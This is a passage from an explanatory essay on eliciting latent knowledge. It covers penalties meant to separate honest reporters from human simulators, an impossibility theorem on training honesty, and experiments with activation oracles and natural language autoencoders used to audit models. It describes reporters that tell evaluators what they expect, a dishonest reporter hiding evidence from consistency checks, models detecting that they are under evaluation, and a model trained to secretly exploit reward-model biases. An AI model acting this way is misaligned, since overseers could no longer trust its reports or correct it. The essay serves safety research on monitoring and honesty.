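A penalty based on when the predictor computes a variable could separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a screen that shows a picture of it, and much later the screen rips. If the predictor works forwards in time, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the end of the video to determine whether a viewer would notice anything wrong. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for its own computation and all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

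Christiano and colleagues reply with an example in which a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is already certain that viewers will think the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be there or viewers are certain to believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty favours a reporter that answers "safe" even when the diamond has been stolen.

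Sharing concepts makes training less likely to produce this shortcut but doesn't rule it out. "The diamond is there or people will think so" is unlikely to be a single variable in the predictor, so the reporter has to find two variables and combine them. A complexity penalty would penalize this extra step, but developers would have to weigh the added length against the time saved, and the balance could differ between predictors.

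### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator relies on the details of one predictor. For example, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator built from scratch needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them the same way. Christiano and colleagues considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

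A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising the predictor it will be used with and giving nonsense answers for any other. This takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as even a very large one can be. For example, a model of every atom in a room can have an enormous number of variables and still follow from a few short laws.

This penalty could be counterproductive if the predictor shares human concepts. If "diamond" is a natural abstraction, the best direct translator might recognise the diamond variable by its relationships to other variables, wherever it is in the predictor. Such a translator would work with many predictors, which is a reason to trust it, but it would be penalised for this.

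### Penalising inconsistent answers

Developers can also compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Christiano and colleagues describe a vault that normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. One harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing the same location in computer memory, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this increase, but people who see the action don't know that it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

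After this action, about half the videos show a safe diamond. A person watching one of these videos thinks it equally likely that the vault stopped the robber and that someone tampered with the camera, and very unlikely that both happened. Averaged over all the videos, the two reporters give these probabilities:

| After the action | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
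| Vault stopped the robber | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's answers imply that tampering and a successful defence almost never occur together, although neither affects the other. This pattern arises because a person uses the wrong probabilities when trying to explain a video. Developers could penalise the pattern without knowing how the tampering works.

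A dishonest reporter might learn to hide the pattern by adjusting its answers. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which could mean running the predictor on many other cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a smaller model instead. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human picture, a model only twice the size of that picture might reveal enough of people's errors. Running that model many times could still take less computation than translating directly from the full predictor.

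Natural abstraction would help most here. The counterexample depends on direct translation taking more computation as the predictor grows. If the predictor has a diamond variable, the direct translator can read it and doesn't have to do the extra work of hiding the suspicious pattern. A reporter that reads a belief variable would still have to hide the pattern, since the beliefs contain it. A consistency check combined with a time penalty could then favour the direct translator even if belief and truth are equally easy to find.

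The check would have to rule out beliefs but not the truth. Christiano and colleagues had no general method for finding such checks, and they suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering, so only one reporter would have to find the diamond variable. This would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

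### The impossibility theorem

Natural abstraction helps only by making the direct translator easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues showed why this matters with a theorem that holds even if the AI and its developers share all their variables.

They represent the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with additional nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it gets. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. In their main example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no direct record of it, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward. For the vault, the diagram would have these parts:

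- Y is whether the diamond is in the vault.
- O is the footage and the plan, which both the AI and the evaluator can see.
- D is the AI's answer.
- E is the evaluator's best guess about Y, based on O.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, whereas an honest answer only has to be the AI's best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward under all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same if the AI is capable enough in this sense and its observations determine the truth. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, but the evaluator must be able to recognise the truth.

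Their first result about training is that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in the training cases, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest. When the evaluator is likely to be wrong, the AI maximizes its expected reward by giving the evaluator's probable answer instead of its own best guess about the truth.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside training. The proof goes roughly as follows:

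1. Consider two goals an agent might have: to give the answer most likely to be true, or to give the evaluator's answer.
2. The evaluator is right throughout training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Under some conditions outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and the goals require different answers.
4. An agent that always pursues the second goal is robustly capable on the training conditions, but dishonest elsewhere.
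5. A training method that might produce any robustly capable agent might therefore produce this one.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the method is to produce the dishonest agent, so an indifferent method might produce honest agents 99% of the time. They summarise the result as ruling out any strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and is certain to produce honesty. But a method that scores only behaviour can still favour some networks over others, for example because gradient descent finds simple solutions first. The theorem applies to such a method only if developers can't tell whether it favours honest or dishonest networks.

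Developers therefore have to give a reason to expect their method to produce honest agents. The penalties on reporters are attempts to provide one. Friedl and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to give feedback during training using tools that interpret a network's internal states.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a related idea, which was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A direct translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two. A human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues didn't have a good definition of a "reason" in this sense, but the reason for the direct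 translator's consistency would be much shorter if the predictor had a ready-made diamond variable.

Adding cases where the observer would be wrong but the operator knows the truth makes the operator the evaluator. The theorem still applies if there are plans that the operator would misjudge.

### Flint's argument about safe ontology identification

Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, asked what would follow if someone solved this problem. His argument concerns an *automated ontology identifier*, a method that takes a predictor and a set of easy cases with correct answers, and returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". It must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

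Meeting the second requirement by even a single case might let the method generalise without limit, because developers could repeat the process. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so they can add these cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor whose computation helps with the remaining cases, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

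Flint found this hard to believe, because in strange situations the right way to extend a concept depends on what people want from it. Surgery that turned a pet dog into its mirror image would leave its body perfectly formed, but the dog would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would do no harm. A reporter trained on ordinary cases would need to know that the mirrored dog is no longer healthy but the mirrored diamond is still a diamond. The training answers contain only facts about easy cases, so Flint asked where the information about human values would come from. He hoped to prove from this that such identifiers are impossible, but didn't find a proof.

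In response to the argument, one person pointed out that a reporter can keep improving forever without covering every case. Suppose it can judge whether a short essay is about astrology, and each round lets it ignore one more blank space at the end. It would handle new cases in every round but never learn to judge an essay with more words. Flint agreed that the guarantee might have to require solving some percentage of the remaining cases in each round.

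Others objected that repeating the process can't create information that wasn't in the original answers. Flint replied that those answers might already contain enough information to settle the hard cases, in which case repetition would only work out what they imply. The requirement of perfect safety matters more, because if each round had a 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, 100 rounds would have only about a 37% chance of adding none. Flint suggested combining reporters that rely on different sensors, but this helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

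The reply most relevant to the SmartVault is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous". A planner that accepts only a clear "yes" would then avoid plans that grind the diamond to dust, without anyone having to decide whether the dust still counts as a diamond. But Flint thought that knowing when a concept no longer applies would itself require knowledge of human values.

Natural abstraction partly answers Flint's question about where the information would come from. If diamonds are already a natural category, the easy answers only need to identify that category, and the rest of the information comes from the predictor. This is more convincing for "diamond" than for "healthy". A good predictor's forecast would include the mirror-image dog starving, and an owner who asked whether it could still eat would find out. But an owner who asked only whether it was healthy would depend on the predictor's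 concept of health having the same boundaries as ours.

### Experiments on easy and hard questions

Early experiments tested whether a simple reporter could find the truth in a model trained to say something else. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models that gave systematically wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear formulas to read the correct answer from the models' activations. The models' outputs separated true statements from false ones less well when "Bob" appeared, and the best method recovered 75% of that gap on questions harder than those used for training. The result was encouraging, but the models' mistakes were artificial and followed a single keyword.

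In the same year, Collin Burns and colleagues studied *weak-to-strong generalisation* by training strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of their teachers' mistakes without seeing the right answers, and corrected more if they were first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take this as support for the idea that a model can ignore mistakes if its own concepts make the truth simpler to learn than the teacher's errors. A shared concept would have to make the direct translator simpler to learn in roughly the same way. But the strong models also copied some mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic ones, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, to be the hardest to remove.

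In their own method, each training prompt describes the evaluator's weaknesses. When people use the model, the prompt instead describes an evaluator without these weaknesses. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and then answers well for a better evaluator than any used in training.

In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Wrongly accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. In the main condition the prompt gave the correct value of s, and in two comparison conditions it gave no value or a random one. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator who gave no credit for mere agreement,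 a setting that never occurred in training. The averages over nine runs per condition were:

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random description | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The nine runs with the correct description varied widely around their average. Six learned to adjust to the evaluator, while the other three kept agreeing with users much as the original model had.

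If the values of s were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, their average was 1, so a model without a description could expect the same reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. This is close to the indifference in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. The description removed this indifference, partly because honest answers earned more whenever s was below 1. The model was therefore trained directly to reject wrong answers for the stricter evaluators, and the final test used an even stricter one.

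In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on biased political articles, written from four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for unbiased writing. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, the model produced even-handed pairs 64.8% of the time if its training prompts had named the correct viewpoint, and 49.8% if they had named none. The original model, without the biased training, scored 82.0%, so naming the viewpoint only partly prevented the loss of even-handedness. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

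For the vault, developers could describe evaluators with access to more and more cameras, and finally one who knows everything that happened. A reporter that correctly predicted this last evaluator's answers would be honest, since that evaluator has only true beliefs. But the training cases would all come from evaluators who can be fooled, so the reporter could instead learn to predict what people *expect* a perfect evaluator to say. The addition experiment avoided this problem because the researchers could check every answer.

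## How well do current tools turn a model's internal states into language?

Christiano and colleagues described a hypothetical reporter in 2021, and researchers have since built working tools that put a language model's activations into English. An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations, while a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes an open-ended description of an activation. Researchers have used both to uncover things that the models under study would not disclose when asked, but both tools also produce a lot of false statements that read fluently.

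### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text, such as a film review, and save its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question, such as whether the review is positive.
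3. As the oracle processes the prompt, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in ordinary words.

In step 3, the saved activation v is first rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle never sees the film review itself. It has to answer from the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as what tone to take. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) just before or after the activations. Predicting tokens needs no labels, but the first two kinds came with known answers, so human concepts enter through the questions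 and the answers that count as right.

The oracles were tested on models with secrets that don't appear in the text. For example, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows encoded instructions without disclosing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so they were generalizing beyond their training. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, a method that only exchanges text with the model did better than the oracle.

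An activation oracle is a kind of reporter, and it too is trained only on answers that someone could already establish. It could therefore become a human simulator, which reconstructs roughly what the text said and answers as a sensible reader would. The token-prediction task trains it to do that reconstruction.

The question can also lead an oracle to a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on electronic locks, it responded with a confident but made-up story about a memorable brand name.

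### Natural language autoencoders

The main proposal in that paper avoids questions altogether. An NLA consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model under study: a *verbaliser*, which turns an activation into text, and a *reconstructor*, which turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the original model, which stays fixed, on ordinary text and save an activation h, typically from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
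2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
3. Give these passages to the reconstructor, which outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

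Always guessing the average activation, h̄, scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be in English. The verbaliser learns to write English in a preliminary stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". The verbaliser is trained to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor is trained to produce activations from the summaries. The FVE is already 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to how it was when that training began. In some early runs without the preliminary stage, the text was garbled even as the FVE rose.

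An NLA therefore gets its human concepts from Claude's guesses about what a model would think. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The main training for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens.

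### What the tools have found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. This led researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

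Developers also want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers generated descriptions of the model's internal states at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They found signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding, although the model never voiced a suspicion there. They also found signs in 26% of cases for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

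Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in the systems that score AI answers, and further training had taught it to exploit those biases secretly, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor with an NLA discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The NLA's own training text didn't mention the study, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it revealed may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

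Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. With nearly all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text itself.

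This is a small but real success at eliciting latent knowledge. The researchers could check it because they had the right answers, and a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, could work out many of them from the text alone. The SmartVault's owner has neither the right answers nor a more capable model that can work them out.

### Why rebuilding the activation doesn't prove the description true

Suppose a predictor's activations only ever encode "diamond present" or "diamond stolen". A verbaliser could write "stolen" whenever the diamond is present and "present" whenever it is stolen. If the reconstructor has learned the same reversal, it will still rebuild every activation perfectly, so the pair will score as well as one that uses the words correctly. Similarly, Quine's swap of "electron" and "molecule" left physicists' predictions unchanged.

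*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a high reconstruction score can't guarantee that people who take the descriptions at face value will learn the truth. Every reconstruction score stays the same if we consistently relabel all the descriptions and have the reconstructor undo the relabelling.

The preliminary training on English summaries makes a complete reversal unlikely, but a description can be false even without a code. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the round trip tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, which a text can do without describing the activation.

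*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that may work like this. A text says that a performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of them end like the real one, which might help the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls wording "grounded but false" if it is untrue but the reconstruction depends on it.

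Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewording descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the NLAs weren't relying much on exact wording or order. But the test might miss a reversal like the one in the vault, because a French translation would preserve the reversed meaning. Removing claims that contradicted each other lowered the FVE much more, so those claims were apparently helping the reconstructor.

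### How often are the descriptions false?

Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI judge answered questions about the original text after reading only the NLA's description, and another checked the description's claims against the text:

| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
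|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions contain a lot of useful information, but most of their claims have no support in the text. Some of these claims may still be true, because a true claim about what the model predicts will come next would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

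The evidence doesn't show that better reconstruction leads to more accurate claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the NLAs for Claude models.

An auditor can place more confidence in the NLA's claims about general themes than in specific details. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are also more likely to be true.

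The reconstructor could in principle provide a confidence score for each claim, based on how much worse the reconstruction gets when the claim is deleted. On average, deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results are too noisy to tell whether a particular claim is true. The score would also be high for claims that are grounded but false.

The vault's owner needs to know whether the case holds the diamond or a convincing fake. Denamganaï tested this kind of distinction on about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. An AI system wrote a true account of each conversation and fluent alternatives that changed one or two claims. A judge then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the judge's performance with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking.

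With the NLA's descriptions, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcripts, it scored 92% to 100%. With an activation oracle's answer to one general question in place of the description, it scored only 19%. The NLA's descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

To test whether a private code explained why each NLA was poor at separating true accounts from false ones, Denamganaï replaced its reconstructor with one that had never trained with its verbaliser. For Qwen, the outside reconstructor did just as well. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better, which suggests that training had given it and the verbaliser some private conventions. Since both NLAs had the problem, private codes can't be the main reason for it.

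### What the descriptions leave out

NLAs seem particularly bad at revealing why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. They asked a judge to work out from the NLA's description whether the mark had influenced the model. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA helped the judge much.

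Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï ran a similar experiment and found evidence against this, at least in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A *linear probe*, a simple formula trained to read one fact from an activation, could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

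One reason is that training gives no reward for some true statements. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no better guess than before. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest expected error is

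2 − 2‖μ‖

This equals 2 with or without the statement, so a verbaliser gains nothing by including it.

Other omissions depend on which layer researchers examine. In models that hide a secret word, some words, such as "snow" and "flag", came through more clearly from an early layer than from the layer the NLA was trained on. For the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive, NLAs revealed the motive when trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when trained on one two-thirds of the way through. An NLA's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

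### Attempts to make the tools more reliable

Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLA the activations from 28 layers and a summary of activations from earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also had an AI judge reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that researchers had added to the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

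More training does not reliably improve the descriptions either. Every test score rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer.

Using a judge also raises the problem of the two reporters again, because the judge can reward only claims that it can check against the text. A verbaliser might learn which claims a reader of the text would accept, rather than learning to describe the activation more faithfully.

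Lek and colleagues propose a remedy, *Flow-NLA*, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from an activation pointing either right or up, the statement "it is horizontal" now rules out "up" and earns a reward. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording, because the goal is still to predict activations.

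Anthropic's researchers read NLA descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

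### Reading the model's concept or supplying a human one

An NLA has an advantage over a reporter trained on human answers because its training favours descriptions that go beyond what a human viewer would believe. If the predictor's activation encodes a theft but the description mentions only a diamond in its case, the reconstructor lacks information about the theft. The verbaliser can get a higher reward by including it, even if nobody has labelled the theft.

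But the verbaliser has to use English to express what it finds. If the predictor uses a concept that has no English name, the description may name the nearest human concept instead. The reconstructor could learn what the verbaliser uses that word for, but people would take it in its ordinary sense. The 20% to 40% of variance that the best NLAs leave unexplained may be noise, or may include the difference between the model's concept and ours.

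Research on evaluation awareness shows how hard it is to tell whether a tool's description matches the model's own concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure by comparing tests with real use, pushing the activations towards or away from awareness, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. The measure generally moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that it would have done the same if the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. In that case, the NLA would be describing a simpler concept as a familiar human idea, "I am being tested". The measure also flagged two of the 50 real coding transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

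A better experiment would use cases where only one of the two concepts applies. Researchers could collect genuine requests that look like exam questions, and tests that look like ordinary requests except for a subtle clue. If the NLA's output mentioned an evaluation for the genuine requests but not for the tests, the NLA would probably be responding to the format.

Changing the activations can provide further evidence. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet. The NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model choose odd numbers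 more often, as the user had asked. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector might work like a new instruction, so the result doesn't establish that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

In the vault example, developers could change "a real diamond" to "a convincing fake" in the description and apply the difference to the predictor. The predicted image from the ordinary camera should stay the same, but the predicted result of a jeweller's test should change. If the predicted image changed and the test result didn't, the NLA's word "diamond" would refer to the appearance of a diamond.

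Researchers could also train a small model to use an artificial category that cuts across English words, such as things that are red in the morning or blue in the afternoon. They would know the model's concept in advance, so they could check whether a tool's descriptions followed the category's real boundaries or those of "red" and "blue". Secret words such as "moon" can't be used for this test, because English already has words for those concepts.

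## What can be done about concepts that humans do not have?

When a model uses a concept that has no English name, a tool that describes activations in English can name only the nearest human concept. Whether developers can do better depends on why the concept has no name. People may never have needed it, it may take too long to explain, or it may be beyond human understanding.

### Learnable, unwieldy and ungraspable concepts

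*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses C_M for the concepts that a machine understands and C_H for those that its human interpreter understands. The concepts that only the machine has are then C_M \ C_H (C_M without C_H). Some of these might become clear to humans with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call only the rest, C_A, "alien concepts". In a broader sense, an alien concept is any concept a model uses that has no short equivalent in human terms.

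They describe the members of C_A both as effectively untranslatable and as fundamentally incomprehensible, which are different things. A description that fills a million pages is useless in practice, even if every sentence in it is easy to understand. It therefore helps to divide C_M \ C_H into three groups:

- *Learnable* concepts are ones that people lack but could acquire from examples or a good explanation.
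- *Unwieldy* concepts have a description in human terms, but it is too long for anyone to use.
- *Ungraspable* concepts are ones that no human could understand, whatever help they had.

The evidence is best for learnable concepts, because researchers have taught some to people. There is at least a simple reason to expect unwieldy concepts. Writing out a network's parameters describes anything it computes, but for a network with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, that description takes 14 billion bytes. Someone reading 2,000 characters a minute, without sleeping, would need about 13 years to finish a text of that length. Many of the network's concepts probably have much shorter descriptions, but some may not. No one has confirmed an example of an ungraspable concept, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because people may fail to understand a concept only because it was explained badly.

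Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But the comparison also shows that such a principle might be of little use in practice. A computer that does a thousand multiplications a second could run the 7-billion-parameter network, given enough memory, but would take about 81 days to produce each word.

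### Can people learn any natural abstraction?

Wentworth thinks humans have the kind of general intelligence that can learn new natural abstractions as they become useful. People ignore many natural abstractions because nobody can keep track of everything, but he claims there are basically none they couldn't learn if they needed to, which would include those in C_M \ C_H. Even if an AI developed a goal involving strange arrangements of molecules, he expects he could probably understand the relevant abstraction once he paid attention to it.

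The history of science gives this claim some support, since people have learned to reason about quantum fields and genes, which their ancestors never needed to understand. However, a natural abstraction only has to be small compared with the system it summarises, so it can still be too large for a person to take in. A person's genome is highly redundant, since nearly all of their cells contain almost the same copy, but it is about 3 billion letters long and would take 95 years to read at one letter a second. Biologists cope by learning what a genome is and looking up the parts they need. This works for most questions, but a question whose answer depends on thousands of distant parts at once requires a computer to combine them.

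Time also limits how many concepts people can learn. Paulo and Belrose's dictionary for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features. If each were a new concept that took an hour to learn, one person would need 63 years of full-time work to learn them all. A team could divide the list, but then nobody would know all the concepts, and a single plan might depend on several that different people had learned.

Wentworth's claim also leaves out useful concepts that are not natural abstractions. Some are easy to learn, such as "rim" and "middle" in Harwood's pixel game, which matter only because of the scoring rules. Others might be hard to learn. Suppose a predictor estimates the odds of a theft from 10,000 weak cues, each of which changes the odds by 1%. If 5,100 cues point towards a theft and 4,900 away, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.3 (1.01²⁰⁰). A person could check any cue without seeing why a theft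 was likely, and there may be no shorter summary of the cues that predicts as well. The predictor's running total would then be an unwieldy concept, and it might not be a natural abstraction, because another predictor might use different cues.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the risk of an AI replacing human concepts depends on the subject. It describes concepts of everyday objects as fairly safe, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become unfamiliar, as physicists have repeatedly replaced theirs, and so are specialised concepts like "pawn", which nobody would invent without a game to play. On this view, a very capable predictor would probably keep something close to our concept of a diamond, but might use unfamiliar physics to work out how a thief could take it.

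### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess has provided the most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have.

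They found candidates as follows:

1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that it had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered.
3. They searched for a vector v that fitted the preferred continuation at least as well as the worse ones at every step, and kept the sum of the sizes of v's entries as small as possible.

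In symbols, the condition in step 3 is

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations in the preferred and the worse continuation. For plans that work by *avoiding* something, the inequality is reversed. Each vector represents one candidate concept.

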